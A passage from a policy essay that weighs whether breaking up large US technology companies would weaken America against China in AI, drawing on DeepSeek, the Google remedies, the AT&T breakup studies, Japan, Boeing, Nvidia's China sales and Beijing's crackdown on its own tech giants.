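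Jamison's reading creates a problem for the China argument, because if a small laboratory can succeed without scale, the United States has less reason to avoid breaking up its largest companies. He could answer that fundamental advances still need a lot of computing power and that DeepSeek partly copied others, since he says it used distillation (training a model on the output of a better one). But that answer would make DeepSeek weak evidence that barriers to entry are low. DeepSeek is also a problem for Khan, because it broke into a market that she described as short of competition. And DeepSeek made an AI model, whereas the government's cases concerned search, advertising and social media, so its success is little evidence of whether anybody could challenge Google in those markets. ITIF's own conclusion, that DeepSeek "does not vindicate or discredit antitrust policies", seems about right.

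The histories of OpenAI and Anthropic fit both accounts too. Neither began inside a large technology company, and both turned the transformer into products that Google had been slow to sell. These start-ups made some of the breakthroughs, but they came to depend on large companies for money and computing power. Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI, and within a month Google had made a deal with Anthropic. Pichai told investors in February 2026 that Google's cloud chips served the leading AI laboratories. A start-up can rent computing power just as well from an independent cloud company as from one that also owns a search engine. It is harder to know whether anyone else would have invested as much so early.

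### The American lead in 2026

The United States spends far more on AI than China. In *Can AI Success Cost the U.S. Its Edge?*, Wu wrote in January 2026 that large American technology companies had spent over $350 billion on AI infrastructure in a year, compared with an estimated $100 billion for all of China. The gap has probably widened since then. Alphabet alone made about $96 billion in capital investments between April and September 2026.

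Wu does not find the figures reassuring. He sees a danger of groupthink because a few companies make most of the spending decisions. He notes that China has put much more money into batteries, solar panels and other industries than into AI. He also suspects that the US companies are spending partly to protect their existing businesses from AI start-ups. If AI proves less useful than they expect, the country will have invested very heavily on the judgment of a handful of executives. AI has advanced a good deal since he wrote, which makes the investment look better, but his point about concentration doesn't depend on whether it pays off.

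American companies also have better access to chips. Khan noted that the US government was already banning sales of cutting-edge chips and chip-making equipment to Chinese firms when DeepSeek released R1, and that the ban had not prevented a serious challenge from DeepSeek.

The models themselves are much closer. Goldstein and Salib describe fast followers about six months behind the leaders, including DeepSeek and Qwen from China, as well as Meta. They offer open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

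The large American advantage in money and chips has therefore produced a lead of months in published models. Defenders of the large companies can reply that those months matter, that the followers learn from the leaders, and that computing power also determines how many people a country's AI can serve. Even if they are right, American strength in AI rests on several companies and a large stock of chips, so the effect of an antitrust order depends on which of these it would change.

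### What the Google remedies would have touched

The Justice Department sought four remedies from Google that can be checked against what AI development needs: revenue, data, compute, staff and distribution (the ways a product reaches its users).

| Remedy | What it touches | What was at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Selling Chrome | Distribution, and through it search revenue | Search earned $224.5 billion in 2025; Chrome's share is not reported |
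| Selling the ad exchange | Revenue | Part of Google Network, which earned $29.8 billion in 2025 |
| Sharing search data | Data | Google keeps its own copy, but rivals improve |
| Selling AI investments (later dropped) | Money and compute for other developers | Stakes in companies such as Anthropic |

None of the four would have taken away Google's data centres, its AI chips or its main AI research staff. A sale of Chrome would presumably have moved some engineers who were adding AI features to the browser.

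Chrome is the hardest to value. Suppose 30 percent of search revenue comes through it, or about $67 billion at 2025 levels. If the buyer kept Google as the default search engine in return for a fifth of that revenue, Google would lose about $13 billion a year. A fifth is roughly the share of its advertising revenue that Google paid to partners in 2025. If the buyer switched to another search engine and every user stayed with it, Google would lose the whole $67 billion, which is more than its research budget. Many users would surely switch back, and Google would also have the proceeds of the sale. Chrome also became more important to AI in January 2026, when Google relaunched it as a browser that can carry out tasks for its user. But people can also use Gemini without Chrome. According to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), Pichai said in October that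 the Gemini app had reached 1 billion users.

The ad exchange is a much smaller part of Alphabet's business. Google Network, which places advertisements on other companies' sites and apps, brought in 7 percent of Alphabet's revenue in 2025, and that figure includes other services and money that Google passes on to the sites. Alphabet spent $45.4 billion buying back its own shares that year, so it could have lost all of Google Network without cutting any research.

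Sharing search data would have done little harm to Google as an AI developer. Goldstein and Salib argue that user data now matters much less to AI progress because developers improve their models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. The larger risk was that rivals would use the data to build better search engines and reduce Google's search revenue. The Justice Department's revised proposal let Google charge a marginal fee for access, according to the Reuters report quoted in Pixel Envy's *U.S. Drops Bid to Make Google Sell A.I. Investments in Antitrust Case*.

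The demand to sell AI investments was the most relevant to the China argument, because it could have cut Anthropic, a leading American developer, off from a major backer. Anthropic would have kept the money it had already received, and a buyer would have taken over the existing stakes, so the risk was to future funding. The stakes also became valuable to Alphabet. *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that Alphabet gained $99 billion on holdings in companies including SpaceX and Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026, then lost $8.7 billion on them in the third.

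Alphabet had money to spare in 2025, but not a year later. Rijo (2026) reported in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that its capital spending reached $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while its operations generated $42.3 billion in cash. It bought back no shares and raised $41.1 billion by selling notes and new stock. A loss of revenue would now mean more borrowing or slower building, so premise 2 is stronger than it was when the judge refused to order the sale of Chrome. The sums at stake in the ad exchange are still small by comparison, since a full year of Google Network revenue would cover less than eight weeks of capital spending at the new rate.

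Outside investors can evidently supply a lot of the money, but they supply it to a company with Alphabet's profits. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, found in Alphabet's quarterly filing that the company was also using its credit to back $98.5 billion of other firms' commitments for data centres and power equipment. This is a real advantage of legal scale that Stoller's distinction does not account for. But the advantage depends mostly on search, and the Justice Department never asked either judge to separate Google's search business from its AI models and data centres.

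## What past breakups and national champions show

The best-known historical case against the China argument is America's earlier rivalry with Japan, which Wu described in his December 2018 column in The New York Times. In the 1970s and early 1980s, many people expected Japan to overtake the United States in technology. NEC was challenging IBM in mainframe computers, Sony was winning in consumer electronics, and Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) supported the Japanese companies. Wu wrote that, by Zuckerberg's logic, the US government should have protected IBM and AT&T. Instead, it put IBM through 13 years of investigation and trial, and in 1984 it broke AT&T into eight pieces.

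Wu accepts that this weakened two of the strongest American companies at a key moment, but argues that it also gave newcomers room to grow. Microsoft and Lotus built a software industry without fear of IBM, personal computers became popular, and CompuServe and America Online rushed into online services. Japan kept promoting NEC's mainframes, bet on supercomputers and never broke up NTT, its telephone monopoly. The country came late to software and personal computers and largely missed the internet boom.

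The causes are harder to establish than the events. The government dropped the IBM case in January 1982 without a remedy, so anything the case achieved came from the pressure of litigation. Microsoft and Apple both started in the mid-1970s, well before AT&T's breakup. Japan's property and stock market bubble burst at the start of the 1990s, which hurt its competitive industries as well as its protected ones.

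The US government also helped its technology companies in ways that Wu leaves out. In 1984 Congress relaxed antitrust law for joint research, fearing that Japanese research consortia were out-innovating American firms. According to Laskai and Foster, this allowed the Defense Department to set up SEMATECH, a consortium of chip companies that helped revive the American industry. Stoller, who agrees with Wu about antitrust, credits earlier government demand, from the Apollo space programme and the Minuteman missile programme, with cutting the price of a silicon chip from $1,000 to $25 by 1963.

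### The loss of telephone equipment

Bateman argued in 2019 that competition policy in telecommunications had helped end the manufacture of network equipment in the United States. Governments that distrust the Chinese supplier Huawei now have no large American alternative.

Some evidence from the breakup of AT&T fits the China argument. Before the breakup, AT&T's local telephone companies bought almost all their equipment from its own manufacturer, Western Electric. Afterwards they were free to buy elsewhere, and Western Electric's share of their purchases fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986 (Watzinger and Schnitzer, *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, 2022). The settlement also barred the newly independent local companies from making equipment. The United States had a trade surplus of $1.1 billion in telecommunications equipment in 1978 and a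 deficit of $2.6 billion in 1988, according to a 1990 report to Congress that the paper cites.

Those two dates are six years before the breakup and four years after it, so part of the decline may have come before the breakup. The strong dollar of the early 1980s also hurt American exporters of all kinds. AT&T's equipment business stayed American for another two decades. AT&T spun it off as Lucent in 1996, the telecoms crash of 2001 ruined many of its customers, and Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006. The breakup let foreign suppliers in, but it can hardly be the only cause of what happened over the next 22 years.

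Bateman's example still shows a gap in Wu's account, because a country can become more innovative overall while losing an industry that it later wants for security reasons.

### What the Bell patents show

AT&T is also the source of the best measurements, because the government acted against it twice with very different remedies.

The Justice Department sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T. AT&T and the Pentagon insisted that the company was vital to national defence, President Truman delayed the case, and in 1956 the Eisenhower administration settled it without a breakup. The settlement required the Bell System (AT&T and its subsidiaries) to license all its existing patents free of charge and stay out of every industry except telecommunications. The free licences covered 7,820 patents, mostly from Bell Labs, the research arm that had invented the transistor.

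Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured how much others later built on these inventions. A new patent has to cite the earlier ones it draws on, so citations are a rough measure of follow-on work. In the first five years, other companies' citations of Bell's patents rose 17 percent relative to citations of similar patents that the settlement did not affect. The increase was 32 percent among start-ups and individual inventors and only about 6 percent among large, old companies. The 2020 version, published under the same title, describes the overall increase in innovation as lasting.

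In telecommunications equipment, though, the study found no increase in innovation. Bell's local companies were still the main buyers, and they refused to connect telephones made by anyone but Western Electric, so a rival could use Bell's patents for free and still have no one to sell to.

This study is good evidence for opening up a dominant company's technology. It can't show what a breakup does, because there wasn't one. The gains also came in industries that Bell was not allowed to enter, so an order that made Google share data but left it free to compete everywhere might achieve less. Judge Brinkema's order in the advertising case at least addresses the problem that held back the telephone makers, because it requires Google to make its products work with competing technology.

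The 1984 breakup went further, separating the local telephone networks from AT&T's long-distance service, its equipment business and Bell Labs. Watzinger and Schnitzer compared American inventors' patents in 232 technology groups where Bell had been active with patents in similar groups where it had not. The two sets had followed the same trend until 1982, when AT&T agreed to the breakup. Over the next eight years, patenting in Bell's fields was 19 percent higher than the comparison implied (95 percent confidence interval 7 to 31 percent), or about 1,065 extra patents a year.

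Other companies produced the increase. Watzinger and Schnitzer used the records of IBM, Kodak and General Electric to estimate how many patents Bell would have filed if it had not been broken up. Its successors filed about 24 percent fewer than that but, by a similar method, more of the highly cited patents. The researchers also found that other telecommunications companies raised their research spending from about 4 to 6 percent of sales, which suggests that these companies had not merely become keener to file patents. When they applied a similar method to the breakup of Standard Oil in 1911, they found a 15 percent rise in oil-related patents.

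These results are evidence against the view that a breakup must destroy a great laboratory. Bell Labs was one of the most productive industrial laboratories ever, and its important work continued after the breakup. However, the figures stop in 1990, before Bell Labs declined under Lucent, and a count of American inventors' patents does not show whose products sold.

*When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech, We Should Look Back to AT&T* (Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2023) gives two conditions for expecting similar gains today. First, the company must control something rivals need to reach customers, as Bell controlled the local lines, and must be using that control to shut them out. Second, rivals must be ready to enter. Many were in 1984, and about half the extra patents came from companies that already held patents in the same narrow field.

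Google's advertising exchange fits this description fairly well, because websites and advertisers meet there and competitors have complained of exclusion. Instagram fits it badly, because selling it would separate it from Facebook, a similar service, and the Bell study provides little evidence about that kind of breakup. In AI, the nearest equivalents to the local telephone lines are probably chips and cloud computing, which the remedies sought against Google and Meta would not have covered.

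### Whether there is time

Two CSIS analysts doubt that the old cases apply. In a 2024 CSIS column on Khan, William Reinsch argued that new companies need time to replace old ones and that China could take markets in the meantime. As he put it, "Hurting Apple helps Huawei." James Lewis made a similar argument in CSIS's *Innovation and Antitrust in Competition with China*. He accepts that good research shows antitrust can increase innovation, but says that the effect is not immediate and that China might pull irreversibly ahead while the United States recovers. He considers the Standard Oil and AT&T cases different because they were purely domestic.

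Patenting in the fields affected by the Bell breakup began to pull ahead in 1983, a year after the announcement and before the breakup took effect. This partly answers Lewis's argument, but a patent can precede a successful product by years, so he may still be right about market share. The trade figures for telephone equipment give his view some support.

The AT&T case raised concerns beyond the domestic market. Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige worried about American competitiveness, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger worried about military communications, and both asked President Reagan to stop the case. Reagan sympathised but refused. Judge Harold Greene then gave the Pentagon a hearing and made the Justice Department address some of its concerns. The final plan included a central control centre that could run the network after a nuclear attack. This is about the best result one could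 hope for from the weak version of the China argument, because the security officials had a specific worry and the court changed the plan to address it without giving up the breakup.

### Competition inside Japan

Wu's picture of Japan as a country of protected champions is only partly right. *Competition in Japan* (Porter and Sakakibara, 2004) describes two groups of industries. The car, consumer electronics and robotics industries did very well abroad, and their companies competed hard at home. Japan had nine carmakers and, in 1987, about 280 robot makers. In the early 1960s MITI tried to organise the carmakers into three groups, but they refused, and Honda entered the market anyway. In chemicals and civil aircraft, the government limited competition, and neither industry became a successful exporter.

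The Japanese companies that frightened Americans in the 1980s were mostly not products of the policy that Zuckerberg's argument implies. The software industry is more direct evidence for Wu's view. MITI delayed IBM's full entry into Japan to help local computer makers, yet in 1998 no Japanese company was among the world's top 20 software vendors. Satellite communications equipment is an exception, because Japan led the world in it even though NTT favoured its usual suppliers.

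Sakakibara and Porter (2001) tested the pattern statistically in *Competing At Home To Win Abroad*. For 77 products, they added up how much the leading companies' shares of the Japanese market moved each year between 1973 and 1990. Large movements meant that companies were winning customers from one another. They compared this measure with each industry's share of world exports in 1991–1993. Industries with more rivalry at home exported more, and those with more cartels or trade protection exported less.

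The later export dates are some evidence that rivalry led to success, but they do not prove it. A growing industry attracts new companies, which shift market shares, so success may have caused some of the rivalry. Cortes, in *Market Share Instability, Concentration, and Trade in Japanese Industries*, reanalysed the same data and disputed Sakakibara and Porter's account of why market shares move, finding that outside pressures mattered more than an industry's own characteristics. If so, their measure of rivalry may partly reflect exposure to world markets.

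Two large companies that keep taking customers from each other would also score highly on this measure. That somewhat strengthens the case for the large AI companies, which do compete hard, but not for Google in search, where it has held roughly 90 percent of the American market for years.

### Boeing

Both sides have used Boeing as an example. According to Stoller, Atkinson's book *Big Is Beautiful* presented the company as evidence that scale matters. Stoller replied that Boeing's size had hidden its declining ability to make aeroplanes. Boeing's revenue first passed $100 billion in 2018. Two crashes of its 737 MAX, in October of that year and March 2019, killed 346 people. Khan traces the company's problems partly to 1997, when it bought McDonnell Douglas, its last American rival in large airliners. She thinks the merger damaged Boeing's culture, and that the company's standing as a national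 champion probably helped the deal win approval.

Boeing's decline may have other causes. The FTC cleared the merger after concluding that McDonnell Douglas was no longer a serious competitor for airliner orders, so blocking the deal might not have saved a rival. Boeing also faced strong competition from Airbus throughout, and it developed the MAX in a hurry to answer a new Airbus model. Poor management and lax safety regulation could account for much of what went wrong. But whatever caused the decline, the United States now has no other maker of large airliners to turn to, which is a disadvantage of having a single champion.

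### Whether the companies' strength is America's

Even a healthy national champion helps its country only if their interests roughly coincide. Sitaraman argued in 2020 that they often don't. He cited the ties that Google, Microsoft and Apple had to China, Amazon's position as one of the largest cloud providers there at the time, and Project Dragonfly, Google's plan for a search engine that would obey Chinese censorship. Under its policy of civil-military fusion, China expects companies to share useful technology with the army, so commercial work there may end up helping the army. Beijing also has leverage over companies that depend on Chinese customers or factories, and those companies may respond by lobbying Washington for policies that suit China.

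Size matters because a few large companies, all exposed to China, leave the United States with few alternatives. In a market with many companies, Sitaraman expects some to avoid China because of cost, strategy or preference. The many companies would also lobby for different things, so no single interest would dominate.

He also considers the opposite possibility, that companies with monopoly profits might be rich enough to do without China, while small companies with thin margins might need every customer they could get. He rejects this because the giants were trying to expand in China. Their efforts show that large companies want Chinese business, but not that smaller ones would want it less. Google is also a mixed example, since it gave up a huge market when it closed its censored Chinese search engine in 2010, and later abandoned Dragonfly after its employees protested.

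Nvidia is a more recent test. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for sales to China of the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits. The company lobbied to keep selling, and in August the Trump administration agreed to license sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December President Trump said he would also allow sales of the more powerful H200, for a 25 percent share. Nvidia was by then the most valuable company in the world, and it still wanted to sell to China. Beijing also had leverage over the company. In September, during trade talks with Washington, China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated Chinese antimonopoly law.

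All of this supports Sitaraman, but AMD's example complicates his remedy. AMD is a much smaller chip company, yet it accepted the same 15 percent terms, so more competition among chip makers might simply mean more companies asking to sell to China. Sitaraman would predict that some companies in a varied market would limit their business with China, as Anthropic did in September 2025 when it stopped serving businesses under majority Chinese ownership. Still, an export rule binds companies of every size and controls such sales much more directly than a breakup would. A breakup also might not reduce Apple's exposure to China, which comes largely from making its phones there, because separating the App Store from the rest of Apple would not move any factories.

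Sitaraman's other argument is about military supply. He notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, found in 2019 that 67 percent of 183 major weapons contracts involved no competition. Stoller adds that the Pentagon depended on a single domestic source for items ranging from flares to high-voltage cable, and on China for key inputs to missiles and satellites. During the Qualcomm case, Michael Chertoff, a former secretary of homeland security, warned that "a single-source national champion creates an unacceptable risk to American security".

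Relying on one supplier is clearly dangerous, but a breakup does not always add suppliers. If Amazon had to separate its cloud business from its retail business, the Pentagon would have the same number of cloud companies to choose from. Splitting the cloud business itself would add one, but it would sacrifice the technical scale that Bateman wanted to protect. The weapons industry is also an imperfect guide, because its companies depend on one main buyer, while cloud companies have millions of customers.

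### How China treated its own giants

The China argument also assumes that Beijing will leave its large companies alone. Sandberg said in May 2019 that Chinese companies would not be broken up. A week later, the commentator Rob Cox pointed out that Tencent had already spun off its music business and Alibaba its financial arm. Cox was more concerned that Western countries would copy China and so let its Communist Party shape their competition rules.

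From late 2020 Beijing acted against several of China's best-known technology companies. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, days before trading was to begin. In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion. That July it blocked a merger of two Tencent-backed video game streaming companies and ordered Tencent to give up exclusive music rights. The same month, the internet regulator ordered app stores to remove Didi, the country's main ride-hailing company, just after it listed its shares in New York. Didi later left the New York exchange and paid a fine of about $1.2 billion.

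Some of China's crackdown on its technology companies was recognisable competition policy. Alibaba had pressured merchants not to sell on rival sites, which is close to the exclusive dealing that Judge Mehta found illegal in Google's case. The orders against Tencent also dealt with exclusion and market power. Didi's case concerned data security and the party's control over a company that had listed abroad, and had almost nothing to do with competition. Ant's case is harder to classify. Regulators had good reason to worry about its lending, but they stopped its listing shortly after Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, publicly criticised them.

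Investors became alarmed, and Alibaba's market value fell from more than $800 billion in October 2020 to less than $200 billion two years later, though pandemic lockdowns and a property slump also contributed. Alibaba then planned to split into six units, but in November 2023 it cancelled the separation of its cloud business, citing US limits on chip exports. At about the same time, its younger rival PDD, which owns Temu, briefly passed it in market value.

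Chinese AI recovered, or perhaps never suffered much. Alibaba itself developed the Qwen models, and in February 2025 it promised to invest 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, in cloud computing and AI over three years. President Xi Jinping had met Ma and other technology executives a few days earlier, a sign that Beijing wanted their help again. The crackdown probably doesn't deserve credit for the later progress, since DeepSeek came from a hedge fund that had not been one of its main targets. But a few years after China severely restrained its champions, its AI models were only months behind the leading American ones.

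However, Beijing did not order Alibaba or Tencent to split up, so Sandberg's narrow prediction has held. The investors' losses are also a poor guide to what an American breakup would cost. Investors were frightened partly because officials could act suddenly and for political reasons, whereas an American company can contest the evidence in open court and appeal, as Qualcomm did successfully.
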